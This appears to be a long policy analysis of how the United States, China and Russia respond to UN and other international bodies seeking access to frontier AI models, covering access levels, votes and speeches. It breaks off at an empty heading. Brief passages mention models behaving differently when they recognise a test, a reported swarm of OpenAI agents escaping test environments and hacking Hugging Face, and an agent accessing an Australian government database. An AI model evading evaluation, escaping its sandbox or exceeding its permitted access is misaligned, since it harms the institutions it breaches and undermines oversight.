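# How great powers respond to international bodies that seek access to frontier AI

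## International AI bodies and the kinds of access they can have

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Since 2024, governments have founded several international bodies to assess such models, compare ways of testing them or discuss rules for them. These bodies depend on information held by a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Those two governments can help share the information, ration it or withhold it. Russia's influence comes instead from its vote in the UN and its veto in the Security Council. There is only a short record of how the three states respond when an international body asks to examine or oversee advanced AI work, and most of it dates from the period since August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created an expert panel on AI.

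Access is what an outside body may see or do, from reading a published report to inspecting a data centre. An access right is a legal power to obtain access that the developer or its government may not simply refuse. A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers its member states have given it, and even a very broad mandate can lack an access right.

### Why a body must go through a company, a government or both

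US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new body of 40 experts. Private firms produced 91% of these models. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and US and Chinese companies develop an even larger share of the leading general-purpose models, almost all of them.

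Only a handful of firms build frontier models, mostly because few can pay for the huge amounts of computing power, data and engineering talent needed at once. The same firms decide which safeguards to add, when a model is fit for release and who may use it.

An international organisation cannot directly compel a frontier AI company to grant access. UN resolutions address states, and a company in California or Hangzhou is subject to the law of the country where it operates. A company can agree to let outside testers examine its systems, but its government may object on grounds of national security. If the company is reluctant, a government that supports access needs a domestic law, or at least some leverage, to make it open its systems.

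*GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) relayed press reports from June 2026 that the White House had told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its model GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Hashim called this a de facto licensing regime. It is weak evidence of a settled policy, because the accounts came through the press and the arrangement was meant to be temporary. Still, if customers needed the government's approval, a foreign inspector would presumably have needed it too.

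Most other governments have neither the models nor the staff to examine them. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) highlights a finding from the Panel's first report that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced systems. A shared international assessor would spare each of them from building its own testing laboratory, which partly explains why demand for such an assessor comes mainly from states that do not develop frontier models.

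### A ladder of access

There is no agreed scale for access to frontier AI. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which records a meeting the London defence institute held with about 40 specialists, noted that access still depends largely on private companies and that the field has no shared operational definition of it. Most of what a body might ask for falls into six levels, ordered roughly by how much the host gives away.

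The lowest level of access is to published documents: research papers, benchmark scores and developers' reports on how they tested new models. Outsiders see only what developers have chosen to disclose, which limits developers' exposure but makes the evidence selective. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models and that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

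Interviews and written answers give outsiders deeper access. They may learn why a company dropped a test, how sure its staff are of a result, or what the staff would do if the next model crossed a danger threshold. The answers can also give away plans, timetables and internal doubts. But the company controls how much it reveals, and outsiders usually have nothing to check the answers against.

Testing a released model lets the tester rely on its own measurements instead of the company's claims. The tester sends the model tasks, through the ordinary interface or a special account, and scores the replies. The results show what the model does for the public with its safeguards on, which may differ a good deal from what it could do without them. For example, a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be highly capable of helping or not capable at all. Some models may also recognise a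 test and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The developer reveals little, since any customer could try the same things, but the tester may give away more by exposing its questions. A model that has seen those questions in training can repeat memorised answers, so evaluators increasingly keep them private.

Open-weight models are those whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, test it and study its internal workings, and neither the company nor its government can withdraw that access. But the training data and the company's internal records usually stay private.

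Testing a model before release lets the tester find dangers while there is still time to fix them or delay the release. The developer can also supply a version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. But testing reveals to the tester that the model exists, how good it is and roughly when it will be released. A government may also worry that the tester will learn of a new offensive cyber capability before the government's own agencies have dealt with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even evaluators invited by companies often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. "Pre-release testing" can mean a week with a restricted interface or three months with an unrestricted model, which support very different conclusions.

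Internal logs, weights and training records are a still higher level of access. Logs show what a model did during training and in the company's own use, including misbehaviour that outside tests did not provoke. Training records show the data, methods and amount of computing used. A tester with the weights can also study the model's activations, the intermediate signals inside it while it works on an answer, and so rely less on what it writes. One tool for this is a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is being honest. The Panel's report concluded that, for closed models, outsiders can assess such a classifier only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. The host risks the most at this level, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the product, training records would help a rival build the next one, and logs may contain customers' data.

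The last level is inspection of sites and computing hardware. Inspectors in a data centre can count chips, read power meters and compare what they find with what the operator declared. They might also find things that nobody declared. The figures for national shares of computing power cover only the largest known clusters, so they would omit a secret one. A visit exposes the layout and security of the building and perhaps the work of other tenants, some of it military. It reveals little about what any particular model can do or how it behaves, so the levels are not a strict sequence.

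Much of the specialist work on access does not cover international bodies. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) covers access to closed models before and after release, but only for evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators, and the same definition would exclude an inspector from an intergovernmental body.

### What the existing bodies may do

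Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue. It may also publish thematic briefs, form working groups and "consult informally with external experts". It updates the General Assembly up to twice a year.

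The resolution's twelve operative paragraphs give the Panel no power to request data, test a model or visit a site, and they don't oblige any state or company to answer its questions. The only people required to disclose anything are the Panel's own candidates, who must declare their conflicts of interest. A scientist at an AI company can share unpublished information with the Panel in an informal consultation, but only if both the scientist and the employer are willing. The Panel's mandate also weakens its case for more access, because it can summarise existing research, as the mandate requires, without running any tests.

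The resolution also excludes military AI from the Panel's work, and the wording became stricter during the negotiations. In a draft that the UN (2025) circulated in June, the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the final text, the resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to" that domain. This limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology, because the same model can write business software and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network. Any government that doesn't want to answer a question about advanced capabilities can easily cite the limit as a reason to refuse.

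The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two each and Russia has one. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings need no UN approval, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is a regulatory or enforcement body. Because members do not act for their governments, an American or Chinese member takes no government instructions and cannot commit a government to granting access.

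States keep some control over the Panel through its mandate and funding. The General Assembly may decide at a review in 2027, well before the members' term ends, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The secretariat works within existing UN resources, and the resolution encourages voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power is financed by three high-income governments and a private fund that originated in technology wealth.

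National testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate AI models, belong to an international network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia are not members. The institutes founded it in November 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes", and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network develops evaluation methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, which covers the choice of benchmarks, comparability between evaluations and ways to bring out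 a model's full ability. Membership does not entitle an institute to see an unreleased model that another member has tested, or the raw results.

The table compares these bodies with the UN Security Council, the European Union's AI Office, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated.

| Body | Creator | Members | Mandate | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Yearly synthesis of existing research on non-military AI | Published documents; voluntary answers |
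| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Open to all UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion of AI governance, up to two days a year | Published documents; voluntary statements |
| Security Council | UN Charter, 1945 | 15 states; China, France, Russia, the UK and the US have vetoes | International peace and security, with power to bind states | Briefings from invited speakers; no standing access to models |
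| Network of national testing institutes | Member governments, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for evaluating AI | Published documents and pooled methods; tests remain with each member |
| WAICO | Founding states, on China's initiative | States that join; seat in Shanghai | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No access right reported |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | Commission staff, acting for the EU | Enforcement of the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models | Legal power to demand documents and to test models under the Act |

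The AI Office is the exception in the last column, and it is a regional body whose powers come from EU law. Its advisers have more limited access than the office itself. The Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under rules from the EU (2025), only the expert in charge of a request and that expert's contributors may see the information behind it. Their access is for a limited time, and the office can refuse it.

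As of 23 November 2026, no worldwide body had a right to access unreleased frontier models, so far as the public record shows. On that day UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted credible and independent oversight to support the framework. The plan included independent tests of advanced models. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* noted that the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, not an agreement, and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's request for talks also suggests that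 no part of the UN system already had the power to test such models.

The Security Council could in principle create a right of access, since it can bind states and has sent weapons inspectors into a country before. Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution, and companies in two of them, the United States and China, build the models.

### A vote, a speech, a seat and a grant of access

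Accounts of how a state "responded" to an international AI body often run together four acts that have little to do with one another.

A state's vote on a body without access rights records its position on a text but doesn't change how open its laboratories are. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which means that no state forced a count, not that every government liked the result. The United States did demand a recorded vote that same morning and cast the only vote against, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions, but the UN summary of the meeting shows that this vote was on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The appointment of the Panel's members went to a separate vote in February 2026.

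Speeches require even less of a government. At the August meeting, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and named sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles for AI governance. Such a statement is good evidence of how a government wants others to see it and which principles it will later have to defend, but it doesn't commit any Chinese company to handing over a test log. A speech can also endorse both sovereignty and transparency, even though the two conflict when an inspector asks for access.

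Participation means sending people to a body's meetings. The United States was to send a senior diplomat to the summit in Bridgetown, and organisers expected Chinese experts too but planned no negotiated outcome, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Participation may benefit the participant more than the body. The US testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST, the standards agency to which the centre belongs, the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The United States gained influence over how others test models, but NIST's account does not mention it giving them access to a model.

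When an outside body has been granted access, someone can name the model, the tester, the dates and the conditions, and can say whether the tester was free to publish its findings. If those details are missing, it is safer to assume that a government has only voted, spoken or attended, and that the outside body has seen only what the public can see.

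## United States opposition to a UN role

The United States used to support international work on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this support through Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024. Biden's diplomats also led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, so his administration plainly regarded AI as a fit subject for the UN. But none of these steps gave an outside body a right of access, so they don't show whether Biden would have let the UN examine an American model.

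The plan for the Panel comes from the same period. UN member states agreed in the September 2024 Global Digital Compact to create the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). They left the details to later negotiations, which ended seven months into Trump's second term.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

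In early 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's nonbinding declaration, though CSIS notes that officials did not yet reject global governance outright. The administration went further in its AI Action Plan that July, complaining that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. The plan also called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, which would ordinarily mean taking part in them.

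The United States let the resolution on the Panel pass without a vote in August 2025. That same morning it forced a vote on an unrelated text, which its delegate criticised for drawing the UN away from its core mission of peace and security. The UN's press summary of the meeting contains no American remark on AI, but it is not a verbatim record and may omit a brief reservation. There is no public explanation of why the delegation let the AI text pass. Perhaps the weak mandate satisfied it, or it did not want to be alone in opposing a text that the European Union and the developing countries' bloc supported.

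The United States openly opposed a UN role four weeks later in the Security Council. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

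Trump had sounded milder that week, telling the General Assembly that the UN could play "a constructive role" on AI, as reported in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. But the United States stayed away when the UN launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part. The United States then told the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

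The Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, and this time the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine).

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", saying she did so "with sovereignty in mind". She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*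 (2026) reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

Almost no other country joined the United States in opposing the list. Its allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted for it, as did Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and of Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. Ukraine abstained. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert whom Russia had nominated. Another 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position, perhaps only because their delegates were absent.

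Britain shared some of the concern about the Panel's quality but responded differently. Its delegate urged the experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that inspects and investigates the UN's own agencies. Although the United States opposes a UN role in AI, it evidently does not object in principle to international inspection of the UN itself.

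### The position after the vote

The United States kept attending other international meetings on AI. Eight days after the vote, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported on Kratsios's speech at India's AI summit in New Delhi, where he led the American delegation. He complained that "too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue" kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

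In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordination with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes him as saying the administration had not yet decided how to proceed in those areas.

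Trump returned to the subject in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had by then called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed the call. Trump said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. He also said the US government would stop using the word "artificial", which he thought made the technology sound fake, and would write "super intelligence" in its documents.

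He said the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He objected to foreign supervision and to anything that would slow growth.

Kratsios set out the policy more fully in the Security Council the next day. He acknowledged that the technology was advancing quickly but said this was no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structures". He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should legislate for their own people. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) also quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

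That warning is somewhat narrower than the February objection. Lovelace had called the Global Dialogue itself an overreach. Kratsios said the United States supported international dialogue on new technologies as long as it did not become regulation. One speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, and Kratsios did not withdraw the earlier objection.

### The stated reasons and the Panel's actual powers

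The Panel does not infringe American sovereignty over AI, because it cannot bind the United States or take information without permission. Governments remain free to decide whether and how to legislate after reading its reports, so they can still follow Kratsios's advice that each government should legislate for its own people. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, made much the same reply in September 2025, when he told NBC News that regulation stays with sovereign states.

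His worry about drift is harder to dismiss. The UN General Assembly resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, to consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The UN advisory body that proposed the Dialogue in 2024 wanted it to work towards a multilateral governance framework. The framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown would go well beyond what the Panel is now allowed to do.

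So a government that wants no global rules has some reason to resist the early steps. But it would also have many later chances to refuse them. A treaty binds only the states that join it, General Assembly resolutions on AI policy are recommendations, and the United States could veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

The complaint about overreach is the weakest of the three. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly must initiate studies and make recommendations on economic, social and other cooperation, and it may set up subsidiary bodies. A yearly review of published research fits easily within that mandate. Human rights, which Lovelace named as a core mission, is also one of the Dialogue's seven listed topics. If AI were outside the UN's competence, the 2024 Assembly resolution on AI that the United States led would have been outside it as well.

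Lovelace had told the UN to concentrate on peace and security. The complaint became harder to sustain in September 2026, when France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on AI as a peace and security issue. France argued that frontier models make it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first Council meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios again rejected new global governance structures at the meeting, so moving the discussion to another part of the UN does not resolve the American objection. An American official could coherently reply that the Council may discuss a threat without regulating a technology, but that reply does not justify opposing a panel that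 only writes reports.

Strategic competition explains much of American policy on AI. Trump told the Assembly that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". A government that believes this will guard unreleased models, training methods and the results of sensitive tests. It has much less to fear from experts who read published papers, because rivals can read them too.

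The Panel could still hurt American companies indirectly, for example by documenting dangers that lead other governments to restrict their products. Another explanation, from CSIS, is that the administration wants to set the world's standards in practice by exporting American chips, models and software, and that norms the UN develops by consensus would dilute that influence. This is an interpretation, but it fits Kratsios's stated ambition to make American AI the global benchmark. It would also explain why Washington spends diplomatic effort opposing a body with so few powers, since the Panel would then be the start of a competing way to set standards.

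The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. Both Chinese members, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, belong to state institutions. Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov kept close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Members serve in a personal capacity, but this does not guarantee that they are free of pressure at home. The resolution's main safeguard is the requirement to declare conflicts of interest, which continues to apply after appointment.

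China and Russia together hold three of the Panel's 40 seats, far too few to dictate a report. A small group could still weaken a report if the Panel required unanimity, and Britain's request for published rules on disagreement addressed that risk.

Lovelace was partly right about the selection. The UN ran an open call with published criteria, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. But the Secretary-General made the final choice, and the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose one expert without also withholding support from the other 39.

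### What Washington can block

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The 117 votes in favour came from more than half of the UN's members, so under simple-majority voting the list would have passed even if every other country had voted with the United States. The recorded vote only allowed the United States to register its dissent and keep the Panel from starting with unanimous support.

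A delegation can also try to delay a decision, but delay, like outright opposition, needs a majority to succeed. At a later meeting in the same session, the United States proposed postponing another appointment until the end of the following week. Ireland objected, and the chair put the proposal to a recorded vote that needed a simple majority, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript.

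A large state has more influence over a text before it goes to a vote. Negotiators who want to avoid a vote will often weaken a draft to keep every state's support, and CSIS describes the resolution on the Panel as a lowest-common-denominator compromise. The public record does not show which limits on the Panel, if any, the United States obtained. Its next opportunity to negotiate is the 2027 review of the Panel and the Dialogue. The United States can bargain over the terms if states again aim for consensus, but if they are willing to vote, it would need dozens of countries to change sides.

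The United States could also withhold money, though this is a less targeted way to oppose the Panel. Because the Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, it has no large budget line of its own for Washington to cut. Refusing to pay UN dues could still hurt the Panel by leaving the secretariat with less money and fewer staff. But under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

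Nextgov reported in June 2026 that Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others, but it named no AI body among them. There is no clear public evidence that the administration aimed any of these measures at the Panel or the Dialogue.

The evidence on staff and data is just as thin. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor from the University of Colorado, sit on the Panel. Neither represents the US government, and no published evidence shows that the government has pressed them to leave. There is also no documented case of the government refusing to give the Panel data, though a refusal might go unrecorded because the Panel can only ask informally.

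The United States did not attend the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, one clear instance of withdrawal. It did send Kratsios to the Security Council that same week and again a year later.

The United States has far more power in the Council, where it can veto substantive resolutions but not procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting or whom to invite. The presidency rotates every month. South Korea held it for the 2025 debate and France for the 2026 briefing, where Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, spoke alongside the heads of AI companies.

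No published account of either meeting mentions a draft resolution on access to frontier models, so the United States had nothing to veto. Diplomats rarely spend months on a text that a permanent member has promised to veto, and Kratsios's speeches left little doubt that he would oppose one. American opposition may not be the only obstacle. The Stimson Center found after the 2025 debate that states were divided on whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

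### The best case for the American view

There is a respectable argument for Kratsios's warning about overregulation. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and the models change every few months. International rules take years to negotiate and are hard to amend, so rules written now could lock in today's mistakes. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and compliance staff that regulation requires more easily than their smaller competitors. American commentators welcomed his stance. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

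This argument has force against a global regulator but is weak against the Panel, whose job is to establish what researchers know before anyone writes rules. Most developing countries also do not seem to share the fear that UN involvement will isolate them. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair part in AI governance.

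Rivals could also capture an international body, especially one with real powers. If inspectors from many countries could examine unreleased American models, some might pass what they learned to their own governments, and the United States would have the most to lose. But CSIS warns that American disengagement leaves a gap that China appears ready to fill. China's ambassador attacked monopoly and "digital hegemony" at the 2026 Council meeting, dpa-AFX reported. The United States could do more to limit Chinese influence by helping to draft the Panel's working rules than by voting against the Panel's existence and then having little say in how it works. This argument for taking part is weaker when a proposal calls for full inspection, because a seat on the board would not prevent the loss of secrets.

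The most practical American argument is that national institutes are better at testing models. They have engineers, secure computers and working relationships with the companies, all of which the UN lacks. Kratsios told the Council that his government had already worked with frontier laboratories to test and evaluate new model capabilities. National institutes can also work under domestic secrecy laws, and they answer to elected governments. The argument is persuasive for testing unreleased models, at least for the next few years, because no international body could do that work now even if every company agreed.

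But a national tester serves its own government, and a model may harm other countries. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an opinion piece, asked how American sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help. Other countries have the same problem with American models. On the day of the Council meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Guterres argued in his last Assembly speech that national measures alone are not enough because AI systems and their risks cross borders, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

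The Panel can gather only what is already public about such incidents. That September it published a brief on how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. After a breach of its own systems, Australia would presumably want more, such as the agent's logs and the results of any tests done before its release.

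Axios (2025) also warned that the United States might be left out of global agreements on how to handle an AI disaster. If a disaster began abroad, the United States could end up asking another country for its records.

Kratsios proposed instead that governments build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate by sharing best practices, the Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. That would help Australia examine any model it could obtain, but would not give it an unreleased model or the internal records of an American company.

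## Chinese and Russian support for a UN forum of limited powers

China and Russia voted for the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, and both want the UN to lead international discussion of AI. Neither is known to have offered the Panel, or any other UN body, access to a laboratory. These positions are compatible because the Panel may only review existing research, so a government can endorse it, nominate experts and praise its reports without granting any access.

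### China's requests and offers

In February China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The UN uses this term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use a technology. Iraq's delegate had already raised the issue on behalf of the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. According to the UN summary of the meeting, he said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that nobody should take this as compromising its core priorities, notably capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes.

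A panel that studies capacity-building needs very little from AI developers, because it can learn which countries lack data centres or trained engineers from public statistics and the governments concerned. To judge whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, it would need the model or the developer's test results. China's request directed the experts towards work they can do without any Chinese company's cooperation, though the Panel could still study dangers and did so in its first report.

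Chinese and Russian officials also often speak of wider access to AI, meaning that more countries should be able to obtain and use it. This is different from access for outside examiners. A ministry in a poor country can run its services on a Chinese model without knowing anything about how the developer tested it.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, academics and civil society. Its sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between richer and poorer countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. The Panel presented its first report, and its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because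 they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

In the session on the AI divide, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked governments to uphold the UN as the "main channel" and to focus on capacity-building, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. That definition is aimed at American pressure on third countries rather than at inspectors. He offered to help other countries share the benefits of AI and extended an invitation to the World AI Conference that China was about to host in Shanghai, a trade fair where companies decide which products visitors see. Xinhua's report is short and covers only one session, so Chinese delegates may have said more about safety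 elsewhere in the programme.

The United States took part at working level, although in February it had called the Dialogue an overreach. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Both powers attended, but neither is reported to have offered anyone a model to examine.

China asked for capacity-building, as governments in general did, so it would be unfair to accuse it of diverting a meeting that would otherwise have discussed inspections. More than 1,500 written submissions came in during the six months of consultations before Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. China's position probably also won it goodwill among developing countries, which have most of the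 votes in the General Assembly.

China's ambassador to the UN in New York, Fu Cong, went further in the Security Council on 23 September, calling for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted states to act against terrorists and criminal networks that misuse AI, develop military AI cautiously, and ensure that humans always make the final decision. He also asked them to coordinate their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global governance framework with broad consensus. Kratsios had rejected new global governance structures at the same meeting, so the two powers' stated positions differed widely.

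They were closer on what they would let others see. In Fu's speech, only the part on emergency response could lead to access, because if a foreign AI agent enters a country's systems, that country will want the agent's logs. But Xinhua's account of the speech mentions no duty for the developer's government to hand them over. A framework that depends on broad consensus would also give China, like any other large state, a good chance of blocking such a duty.

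Fu made one specific invitation, which was for more countries to join the Chinese-initiated WAICO. Two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also due to brief the Council that day, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

Fu's support for open source is a better argument for China's openness, since the Panel's experts can test an open-weight Chinese model without asking Beijing. But Fu encouraged the practice without committing any company to continue it, and outsiders can learn nothing from published weights about the next model still in the laboratory.

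In October China released a progress report on its own AI capacity-building plan, which it had announced in 2024. It released the report at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The forum brought together nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organisations, according to Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026). The report covers two years of cooperation projects, practical experience and case studies, according to the Foreign Ministry, as relayed in Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026).

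The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that every country should gain the underlying ability to develop AI independently, and that developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice. He added that China had promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, which passed by consensus, and had then set up a group of friendly states to pursue it. This is evidence of sustained diplomatic work, but the document, as the ministry described it, covers what China has done for other countries and does not cover what Chinese models can do or how their developers test them.

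At the forum's opening, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, again called for an early framework with broad consensus that would keep AI under human control. During the event he also told two American visitors that China and the United States, as the leading AI countries, should jointly discuss rules and standards that apply worldwide, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸外長王毅：中美有責任共同發展、管控AI* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with making the UN the main channel. Wang may have meant that the two governments would bring joint proposals to the UN. But if they settled the standards first, the other 191 members could do little more than accept or reject them.

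### A testing standard without a tester

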